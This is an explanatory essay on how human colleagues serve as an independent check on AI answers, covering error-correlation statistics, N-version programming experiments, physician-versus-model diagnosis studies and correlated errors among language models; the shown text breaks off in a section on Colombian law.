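# Colleagues and communities as an independent check on AI answers

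## What makes a second opinion an independent check

AI assistants like ChatGPT now answer questions that people used to ask one another, such as what a rash might be or why a program keeps crashing. The answers are often right, but when one is wrong, the person who asked may be unable to tell. Many people learn of such a mistake only because a colleague, a member of an online forum or an expert working for the other side in a dispute knew better. A person's expertise network consists of the colleagues, acquaintances and communities whom the person can ask, or who see the person's work and can object to it.

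An AI assistant is quick, always available and, on many questions, more accurate than a colleague, so asking it instead can be the sensible choice every time. But when nearly everyone makes that choice, fewer people can notice a wrong answer, the same wrong answer can reach many users at once, and over the years people may lose the knowledge they would need to supervise more capable AI.

### The argument as a chain of claims

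The argument has six parts, and evidence could count against any one of them while leaving the others standing.

1. Human experts err on different questions from AI systems.
2. A second AI system is a poorer substitute for a human colleague, because it shares more of the first system's errors.
3. People catch an AI's errors only if they judge for themselves and do not merely approve what they have read.
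4. Questions are moving from people to AI.
5. Expertise that people no longer use decays.
6. The loss matters for oversight, meaning the work of evaluating, correcting or stopping AI systems, as those systems grow stronger than the people who oversee them.

The argument depends most on the claim that people and AI make different errors. If a colleague is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, people lose no safeguard when they stop asking that colleague. The claim that skills decay matters less in the short run, since an expert whom nobody consults catches no errors even if their skills are intact. The argument could hold even for an assistant that is more accurate than every colleague, because no step requires AI to be less accurate than people.

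### Independence and error correlation

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that a second reader of a doctor's diagnosis reduces error only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the doctor. This condition is called complementarity, and it means that each reader could correct some of the other's errors. Health systems often bring in a language model as the second reader on the assumption that one more reader can only help.

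Doctors and language models may make different mistakes because some of their mistakes have different causes. Tired and burnt-out physicians report more major errors, and physicians give too much weight to diagnoses they have met recently. Language models invent references, and their accuracy shifts when the same clinical facts are put in a different order. But their mistakes may also overlap. A model trained on human medical writing may have learned human mistakes from it, and in breast screening, the lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. Amoei and colleagues conclude that a hospital has to measure the overlap on its own cases, though they cite a comparison by Zöller and colleagues in which doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors did from each other.

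Two sources err independently if learning that one is wrong on a question does not change the odds that the other is wrong. An independent check aims for this by having someone form a second judgement without seeing the first or relying on the same source. This does not guarantee independent errors, because two people working separately can still make the same mistake.

To measure how often they do, one sorts every question into four groups: both right, only the first source wrong, only the second wrong, both wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, define ten statistics of this kind for automatic classifiers, and two of them suit a person checking an AI. The double-fault rate is simply the share of questions on which both are wrong. The error correlation, usually written φ, compares that share with chance. If one source is wrong on a share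 p of the questions and the other on a share q, independent errors would coincide on pq of them. φ is the excess over pq, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Solving for the double-fault rate gives

P(both wrong) = pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

At φ = 0, the two sources make errors on the same questions no more often than expected by chance, and at φ = 1 their errors always coincide. If φ is negative, they tend to err on different questions.

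If an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions (p = 0.1) and a colleague is wrong on 200 of them (q = 0.2), then pq is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12. The four groups are then as follows.

| φ | Both wrong | Only the AI wrong | Only the colleague wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 180 | 720 |
| 0.4 | 68 | 32 | 132 | 768 |
| 0.6 | 92 | 8 | 108 | 792 |

A correlation that sounds moderate can remove nearly all the value of a check. With uncorrelated errors, the colleague is right on 80 of the 100 questions that the AI gets wrong, despite being wrong twice as often as the AI overall. At φ = 0.4 the colleague is right on only 32 of them, and at φ = 0.6 on only 8. At these error rates φ cannot exceed about 0.67, the point at which the colleague misses all 100. Only sources with equal error rates can reach a φ of 1.

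Correlated errors also make a disagreement weaker evidence that the AI is wrong. Suppose every question has two possible answers. With uncorrelated errors, the AI and the colleague disagree 260 times, and the AI is wrong in 80 of those cases, or 31%. At φ = 0.6, they disagree 116 times and the AI is wrong in 8, or 7%. Someone who works with both for a while will then notice that the AI is nearly always right when the two disagree, and will have decent grounds to stop listening to the colleague.

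Accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a checker. A second source that is exactly as accurate as the AI, and whose errors correlate with the AI's at φ = 0.6, has the right answer to 36 of the AI's 100 errors. A colleague who gets 30% of all questions wrong, but whose errors correlate with the AI's at only 0.1, has the right answer to 56. The colleague also raises more false alarms, getting about 256 questions wrong that the AI had right, compared with 36 for the second source. Whether the colleague is still the better choice depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with losing an hour to argument.

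When both sources are rarely wrong, even a small correlation between their errors (φ) multiplies how often they are wrong together. Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical audit of 1,000 diagnoses in which the clinician alone errs in 8% of cases, the model alone in 6%, and both in 1.5%. Independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases, so shared errors are 2.1 times as common as chance predicts. Yet φ is only about 0.1, and the clinician is right in 60 of the 75 cases that the model gets wrong, so the check keeps most of its value.

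Their example also suggests how much evidence it takes to judge independence. Suppose a hospital tolerates shared errors at up to 1.2 times the chance rate and wants to be statistically confident that the true rate is below that limit. A pair whose errors really are independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few workplaces could collect that many cases with known right answers, so most will have to guess at φ.

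When the AI and a colleague are both wrong, the error may still be noticed. Two wrong answers always match on a yes-or-no question, but they can differ on an open-ended one. If the AI suggests a dose of 50 milligrams, the colleague says 5 and the correct dose is 20, both are wrong, but the mismatch gives them a reason to check again. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, separate identical wrong outputs from differing ones for this reason, and observe that a detected failure is potentially less serious because control can pass to a higher authority. They still count both kinds as failures, since software that flies an aircraft may leave no time for a higher authority to step in. People in an office usually have that time, in which case the 68 shared errors at φ = 0.4 are an upper limit on the errors that go unnoticed,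 and the true number depends on how often the two sources give the same wrong answer.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers had a practical reason to care about independence long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand should fail together on one in a million.

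In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same fault from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference version that had already been through several million.

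Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that if the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

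In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain the common faults. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the student with the most real-time programming experience made several of the same mistakes as the others. Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways.

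Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize this result. They had tested one small program, most of their programmers had little professional experience, and they wrote that N-version programming might still work, though less well than the theory predicted. Its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

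Eckhardt and Lee had explained that programmers can fail together without any contact, because some inputs are hard for everyone. An input's difficulty is the share of all programmers who would get it wrong. The chance that a randomly chosen programmer fails on a random input is the average difficulty. The chance that two both fail on it is the average of the squared difficulty, which equals the square of the average plus the variance. Their failures are therefore independent only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

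The gap is small there because the two conditions hardly differ. It would be larger if two experts were each wrong 5% of the time on 900 ordinary questions and 55% of the time on 100 hard ones. Each would make 100 errors in all. Even if they never spoke, they would both be wrong on about 33 questions, compared with 10 if their errors were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a system needs seventeen versions to reach the reliability that the independence formula predicts for five. On inputs that more than half of the programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the majority vote worse.

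The same algebra applies to two different kinds of source, and it gives the first claim in the chain an exact meaning. For a person and an AI, the excess of shared errors over chance is the covariance between how hard a question is for people and how hard it is for AI. The excess is zero if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, and negative if people do best where AI does worst. Either result requires a difference in which questions people and AI find hard, which answering separately does not create.

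Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding systems in place of the students. Among 48 programs that passed the entrance test, two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common fault was computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. This fault appeared in programs from different vendors' systems and in different programming languages.

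Even so, majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which had failed 10,469 tests on its own, and the worst trios still failed 419. Voting removed errors peculiar to one program but did little about errors that many programs shared. Colleagues who are only partly independent can help one another in much the same way, by catching individual errors but few of the ones they share.

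### When the second opinion comes from the same place

Hard questions lead people to make the same errors even when they work separately, and a shared source does so more directly. Suppose the colleague in the 1,000-question example, whose errors were uncorrelated with the AI's, starts answering half of the questions by asking the same AI and passing on its reply. The colleague then repeats all 50 of the AI's errors on that half and shares 10 on the other half, so 60 of the AI's 100 errors go uncorrected instead of 20. The colleague's own wrong answers fall from 200 to 150, so anyone who rates colleagues by accuracy will see an improvement, even though this one is now half as useful as a check. A colleague who forwards every question will be exactly as accurate as the AI and will correct none of its errors.

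In practice, the check may still have a little value. Amoei and colleagues note that a model can return different answers to identical inputs, and a colleague who knows the field may question a reply that looks odd.

In medicine, colleagues already consult the same AI. The Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), originally published in The New York Times, describes a night shift at Mount Sinai hospital in New York when a patient arrived with puzzling symptoms. Within seconds, the emergency doctor's three younger colleagues, two medical students and a resident, were all consulting OpenEvidence, a free AI app for physicians. If the doctor had asked each of them for an opinion, three matching answers might have amounted to one, since all three could have come from the app. According to the article, more than half of American physicians use the app regularly. Gizmodo's *Your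 Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites a higher figure from NBC News, about 65% of doctors in April 2026. The app links each answer to research articles, and a doctor who opens and reads them regains part of the independent check.

People relied on common sources before AI. Knight and Leveson let their students use whatever reference books they liked, reasoning that two companies might also own the same book. But two readers of the same textbook have to apply it to the case in front of them and can do so differently, whereas an AI assistant also does that step for them.

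The average of many people's estimates tends to beat the individual estimates because errors in different directions cancel. Spiro (2026) argues in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that if many people consult the same few models, the number of independent estimates in the crowd approaches the number of models, or fewer, since the errors of the three models in the study correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro looked for this effect on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than their common movement towards the truth would explain. This is only weak evidence that the danger is absent, because the test had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users, who forecast considerably better than the models,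 had little reason to copy them.

People are also bad at noticing a common source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments in which participants were equally confident in a conclusion whether the agreement behind it came from several independent primary sources or from only one. This happened even right after they had said that independent sources were more believable. RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe* describes a more encouraging later result, in which people gave more credit to a true consensus once they understood that the pollsters behind it had gathered their evidence separately. A colleague may therefore help the listener just by mentioning that they asked the assistant.

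### Checks that people seek and checks that come unasked

A person may get a second opinion by asking a colleague to look at an answer, or because a colleague happens to see the work and objects. Writing about how groups of AI agents should organise research, Törnberg (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* between independent review, in which reviewers should record their assessments before they see one another's, and open criticism, which anyone may raise against a finding after its publication.

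When people have to seek out a second opinion, its value as a check depends on which answers they doubt. If the person in the 1,000-question example takes one answer in ten to the colleague, with no sense of which answers are wrong, the colleague would correct only about 8 of the AI's 100 errors, even if their errors are uncorrelated. The colleague would correct about 80 if shown every answer. A person who could tell which answers were likely to be wrong would get more of the errors corrected. But as Amoei and colleagues point out, a wrong answer in a confident tone reads much like a correct one, so the person has little basis for choosing which answers to check.

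An unrequested check can catch errors that nobody suspected, because it depends on other people seeing the work rather than on its author doubting it. A pharmacist reads a prescription, for example, or another programmer comes across an odd line of code. These people have normally seen the first judgement already, so their check is not strictly independent, and a hurried reader will be inclined to accept what is on the page.

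Someone who seeks a second opinion from an AI instead of a colleague gets a different answer, often a better one, and can still ask a colleague later. Opinions that colleagues would have offered unasked are easier to lose. The chat is private, so a colleague who tried the same fix last year and saw it fail never learns of the question and doesn't know to offer a warning. How much of this unasked advice is lost depends on what happens to the finished work. A prescription still goes to a pharmacist, but a decision that someone makes alone after a chat may reach nobody who could object.

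## Doctors and language models diagnosing the same 2,133 cases

Whether a doctor would catch a language model's mistakes depends on which cases each of them gets wrong, and finding that out requires both to diagnose the same cases separately. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with five language models and 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students post cases and try to diagnose each other's.

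Each case is a vignette, a short text with the patient's symptoms, history and test results. *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes a sample case about a 40-year-old woman whose chest pain has worsened over two weeks. She also has a cough, a fever, wheezing and a normal X-ray, and her social history mentions recent construction in Ohio. The writer of each case supplied the correct diagnosis, and the platform's medical editors checked that the vignette contained enough information to support it before anyone else attempted the case. About a third of the cases had more than one accepted answer.

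The 3,669 physicians gave 40,762 answers, or about 19 per case. Of these physicians, 59% described themselves as residents, who are still in training, and 37% as fully qualified attending physicians, but the two groups scored similarly. The five models were Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B, all from 2023 and 2024. Physicians could enter one diagnosis or a ranked list, whereas the researchers asked every model for its five most likely diagnoses. This puts the physicians at some disadvantage when answers are scored by whether they include the right diagnosis.

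### Scoring and combining the answers

People and models can word the same diagnosis in many ways, so the researchers matched every answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of more than 360,000 medical concepts. Their software ignored differences in spelling, plurals and filler words, then looked for an entry with exactly the same remaining words. It found one for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses, 78% of the models' and 90% of the correct answers. For the rest, a language model trained on medical texts picked the entry closest in meaning. For example, it matched "Chlamydia infection" to "Chlamydial infection (disorder)". The two methods agreed 99.4% of the time on diagnoses that both could match, but those were the ones that were easy to match. If the software matched a case's correct answer to the wrong entry, every doctor and every model would be marked wrong on that case,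 so matching mistakes tend to overstate how often errors are shared.

The simplest accuracy measures are how often the right diagnosis came first and how often it was in the top three or top five. The mean reciprocal rank is an average score over all cases. A list scores 1 if the right diagnosis is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and 0 if it is missing. The earlier version of the paper includes the following results.

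| | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.7% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4 | 44.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 40.8% | 55.4% |
| Mistral Large | 38.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 23.1% | 44.8% |
| All five models combined | 48.2% | 71.8% |

Individual physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of cases. Every model except Llama 2 beat the average physician, and the five models combined did better than 85% of the physicians on the cases those physicians attempted.

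Zöller and colleagues combined several opinions by scoring diagnoses on the same scale of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, multiplying each score by a weight for its source, and adding up the scores for each diagnosis. They set the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested the result on the rest, repeating this with different splits. Each time a source was right on one of the cases used to set the weights, its weight rose by the share of the group that was wrong, so it gained most when it alone was right and nothing when everyone was. Most physicians had attempted too few cases to get their own weights, so they all shared one.

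Suppose a model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a physician lists only the clot. With equal weights, the clot wins by 1.5 points to 1. Pneumonia would win only if the model had more than twice the physician's weight. The physician can therefore correct the model's first choice even when the right diagnosis is on the model's list.

Adding one physician improved the results of all five models, even though four of them were more accurate than the average physician. Adding more physicians improved the results further. Even Llama 2 generally made a group of physicians slightly more accurate, and replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models improved the group's results. Someone who has several colleagues to ask may therefore gain more from a good model than from another colleague. Colleagues also helped one another without AI. The Max Planck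 Society's *Collective intelligence makes fewer diagnostic errors* describes an earlier study of 1,333 cases from the same platform, in which single diagnosticians were right 46% of the time and the pooled diagnoses of ten were right 76% of the time.

### How many of the model's misses a doctor would catch

The models failed to list the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. When a model missed it, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place. In 1,000 cases, the strongest model would miss the right diagnosis about 340 times, and a typical physician would list it in about 100 of those.

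That is a safeguard, but a weaker one than independent errors would provide. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so if their misses were independent of the model's, they would also have listed it in 51% of the cases the model missed. They did worse because many of those cases were hard for them too. Physicians and the strongest model both missed the right diagnosis in about 24% of all cases, compared with the 17% expected from independent errors. With the weakest model, it was about 34% compared with 26%. The formula for joint error gives an error correlation of about 0.3 in both pairings.

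Having the model check the physician would expose more errors than the reverse. A typical physician would miss the right diagnosis in 490 of the 1,000 cases, and the strongest model would list it in about 250 of those.

A group of five physicians caught 55% to 65% of each model's misses. Groups caught more than individual physicians did mainly because they knew more, missing the right diagnosis in only 22% of cases. Zöller and colleagues describe such groups as more complementary to the models than individuals are, but the groups' errors were no less correlated with the models' errors than an individual's were. The correlation was between 0.3 and 0.4, probably somewhat higher than an individual's, because pooling removes the slips of individual physicians and leaves the cases that most of them get wrong. When a group missed a diagnosis, a model listed it only 17% to 32% of the time.

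When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong first diagnosis more often than a model and a physician who were both wrong. In such cases, a physician is therefore more likely than a second model to disagree with the first model and reveal that there is an error. Models also agreed with each other more than with physicians overall, but the difference was especially large when both parties were wrong. Two sources will rarely pick the same wrong diagnosis by chance from tens of thousands of disorders, so the models probably shared some of the reasoning that led to their errors.

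Zöller and colleagues mention that a hospital could make use of this by asking another doctor for advice only if the first doctor disagrees with the models or lacks confidence. This would save a lot of time, but the hospital would never ask for that advice when a confident doctor made the same mistake as the models.

Some errors do cancel out, but a physician and a model both missed the right diagnosis in a quarter to a third of cases. The Max Planck Society's press release on the study, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, leaves out those cases when it attributes the results to errors that "cancel each other out".

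The benefit may also be smaller in hospitals. The platform's editors favour instructive cases, which leaves out many of the simple ones that doctors see every day and perhaps some of the hardest. Physicians were wrong more often on these vignettes than studies of real clinics and emergency departments usually find, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement in accuracy as an upper bound on the improvement to expect in practice. Two of the researchers have a financial interest in the Human Diagnosis Project.

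The physicians and the models worked from the same text, so the study doesn't measure how much a colleague can help by knowing the patient. A colleague who has examined the patient or treated her before can catch an error that nobody could detect from the vignette.

### More accurate models leave harder errors

The five models are now old, and later ones are much better at diagnosis. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A model like that makes fewer errors, but doctors could catch a larger or smaller share of them.

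Physicians may catch a smaller share of models' misses as models improve. In Zöller and colleagues' data, they caught about 38% of the weakest model's misses but only 30% of the strongest model's, even though the error correlation was about the same. If that correlation stayed at 0.3 while a model's miss rate dropped to 10%, and physicians still missed 49% of cases, they would catch only about 6% of the model's misses. But the correlation would fall if models improved mostly on cases that people also find hard, and rise if they improved mostly on cases that people already get right.

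Only small studies have looked at this overlap with recent models. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with intermediate and senior physicians on 40 cases, counting a group as right on a case if more than half of its answers were correct. Before the physicians saw any AI output, the model and both groups of physicians were right on 16 cases, only the model was right on 13, and only the model and the senior physicians were right on 7. All of them were wrong on the other 4, so neither group of physicians would have corrected the model on any case. But the model missed only four cases, and physicians who could catch 30% of such errors would still catch none of four about a quarter of the time. Individual physicians may also have been right where most of their group was wrong.

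A larger comparison, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026), tested eight physicians and five AI systems on 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Four of the systems were general models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3). The fifth was Doctorina, a commercial product for patients that coordinates several OpenAI models. Six of the nine authors have ties to Doctorina, including its co-founder and chief medical officer.

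The physicians and the AI systems had to question a simulated patient, played by o3 from a fixed bank of facts, before naming the most likely diagnosis. Doctorina matched the reference diagnosis in 82% of cases, the four general models in 67% to 79%, and the physicians in 57%. The physicians each worked through 30 cases in a single session of about six hours, with no reference material, and the reviewers could see which answers came from Doctorina. Both are reasons for caution about the size of Doctorina's lead, but they matter less when asking which cases everyone missed.

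All five AI systems missed the reference diagnosis in eight cases. In seven of the eight, so did every physician who attempted the case. Physicians missed 43% of cases overall, so if the eight had been no harder for them than the rest, one would expect them to miss at most three or four. The probability of their missing seven by chance would be a little over 1%.

This is the strongest evidence here that people and current AI can share blind spots, but it doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 30% to 38%. Cases that all five systems missed are bound to be unusually hard, and someone who consults a single model will mostly see errors on other cases. Doctorina, for example, missed 27 cases, and at least one of the other four systems got 19 of those right. Nkansah and colleagues report physicians' performance only on the eight cases that every system missed, so their results don't show how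 often a physician would have corrected any one model.

A miss was also less serious in the study by Nkansah and colleagues, who counted every case in which the right diagnosis wasn't the first choice. Zöller and colleagues counted only the cases in which it was missing from the list entirely. In 23 of Doctorina's 27 misses, its first choice was one that the case writers had listed as a reasonable alternative.

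When every doctor and every AI system disagree with the reference answer, the answer itself may be wrong. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compares ten models' diagnoses of hospital cases with reference diagnoses from expert panels. Senior physicians then re-diagnosed the 20 cases in which the models and the panels disagreed most. Judged by these new diagnoses, nine of the ten models were more accurate than the panels. The panels' mistakes are probably concentrated in the most disputed cases, so reference answers in general may be more reliable than this. Still, some errors that doctors and models appear to share may be correct diagnoses that were marked wrong. Some apparent rescues may also be false, if the doctor's diagnosis and the reference answer contained the same mistake and the model's diagnosis didn't.

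### Auditing the overlap in one hospital

A hospital can't tell from these figures how its own doctors would perform with its own patients and the model it plans to buy, so Amoei and colleagues propose a paired-error audit. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and a treatment plan without seeing the model's answer. Evaluators then run a fixed version of the model on the same information, score both against a standard chosen in advance, and sort the cases into four groups according to whether the clinician, the model, both or neither was right. Their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases looks like this:

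| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

If the hospital let the model replace the clinician's judgement, the 60 errors that only the model made would reach patients. The model could help prevent the 80 errors that only the clinicians made.

The 95% confidence interval for the shared errors runs from 0.9% to 2.5% of cases. Even the low end is above the limit of 1.2 times the chance rate, so this pair would fail the audit.

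Shared errors are so rare that even an independent pair would seldom pass with 1,000 cases. At these error rates, the expected number of shared errors for an independent pair is 7 per 1,000 cases, and the limit is between 8 and 9. Chance will often move the count by two or three in either direction, so the hospital would have to find two shared errors or fewer to be statistically confident that the true rate is below the limit. With 20,000 cases, the expected number is about 143 and the limit is 171. The hospital could then accept up to 145 shared errors, and an independent pair would pass more often than not.

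A hospital may not need to prove independence, though. In Zöller and colleagues' study, adding a physician helped every model, even though physicians and models missed the same cases 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as expected by chance, which would also exceed the limit. The hypothetical clinician looks worse by this measure, which exaggerates overlap when errors are rare. But that clinician corrects 80% of the model's errors, compared with 30% to 38% for the physicians in the study.

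The share of the model's misdiagnosed cases that clinicians get right is more directly useful, and a hospital can estimate it from fewer cases. In the hypothetical audit, that share is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 87%. This is precise enough to show that clinicians are a valuable check on the model, although the same 1,000 cases are far too few to show that the clinicians' errors are independent of the model's.

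Errors that cause serious harm are harder to measure because they are rare. If about 1% of cases involve such harm, 1,000 cases will contain only about ten, too few to estimate reliably how often clinicians and the model fail together. Amoei and colleagues want a stricter limit for these cases, which would take even more data to verify. They also want the hospital to repeat the audit after any major change to the model, because a new version can be more accurate on average and still fail more often on the cases that clinicians get wrong.

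## Asking a second AI model instead of a colleague

Someone who doubts an AI's answer can ask another company's AI the same question and see whether the two agree. This takes seconds and doesn't interrupt anyone. If models from different companies made unrelated mistakes, a second model could do much of the checking a colleague does, and losing the colleague would matter far less.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

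*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap in models' errors on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards that test models on multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand.

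Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, the models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third for random choices. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choices. On the résumés, the models also tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair.

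Choosing a model from another company helps only a little. On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised the rate of matching errors by about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, having the same developer raised it by only 2 points. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A user who checked one against the other would almost never have discovered an error.

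More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When two models of average accuracy both got a question wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74%. People who want a second opinion will usually pick another leading model, whose mistakes will tend to resemble the first model's.

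The overlap also affects users who ask one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because the grader marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the grader marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

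### The effective number of sources

Statisticians can express this overlap as the number of independent sources that would be equally informative. Suppose that n sources have errors of equal variance σ², and that the errors of any two of them correlate at ρ. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. The average of n_eff independent sources would have variance σ²/n_eff, and setting the two equal gives

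n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

A group of n sources is equivalent to n independent sources if their errors are uncorrelated, and to a single source if their errors always coincide. Between those extremes, each added source helps less than the last, and the group can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent sources, where ρ is the correlation between any two sources' errors.

| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 3 sources | 10 sources | Upper limit |
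|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The correlation of 0.77 comes from Spiro, who asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three pairs of models had error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, so the three models were worth about 1.2 independent sources. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1 independent sources.

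This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The human range comes from other research, and Spiro's measure creates some correlation by comparing every forecast on a question with the same outcome. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The models are also old, and they may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three were correct and extremely confident, but excluding them barely changed the correlation (0.78).

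Spiro's test of whether the Metaculus crowd had copied the models found no detectable effect, but it was too small to rule one out. By the best estimate, the crowd had moved about 2% of the way towards the models' forecasts, beyond its movement towards the truth. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3% away from the models to 7% towards them. Spiro estimates that a test with adequate power would need about 500 questions instead of 179.

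Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT existed, Metaculus users overestimated the probability of "yes" on much the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro concludes that the models inherited people's biases from their training data. If so, a colleague may share them. But five topics are too few to establish where the models' biases came from, and the resemblance disappeared in questions settled after ChatGPT's launch.

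*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares models with people more directly. Nine models from seven companies had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Across 1,000 items, the models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. On this dataset and two similar ones, nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 votes, while Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8, which implies that human errors correlated at roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The human figures come from simulated panels that treat annotators as interchangeable, and people had an advantage because the human majority defined the correct answer.

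Kohli also found that the models with the most similar errors came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error correlation of 0.60, higher than the correlation between OpenAI's two models. Telling the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Studies of other tasks give similarly low numbers. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models estimated unknown quantities, different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty such answers would be worth about 1.65 independent ones.

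Asking the same model again is even less useful. In that study, repeated answers from one model had errors correlated at 0.91, so thirty of them would be worth only 1.1 independent answers. Consistent answers can also be falsely reassuring. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses GPT-4.1's answers to graduate-level science questions, each asked 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

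### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

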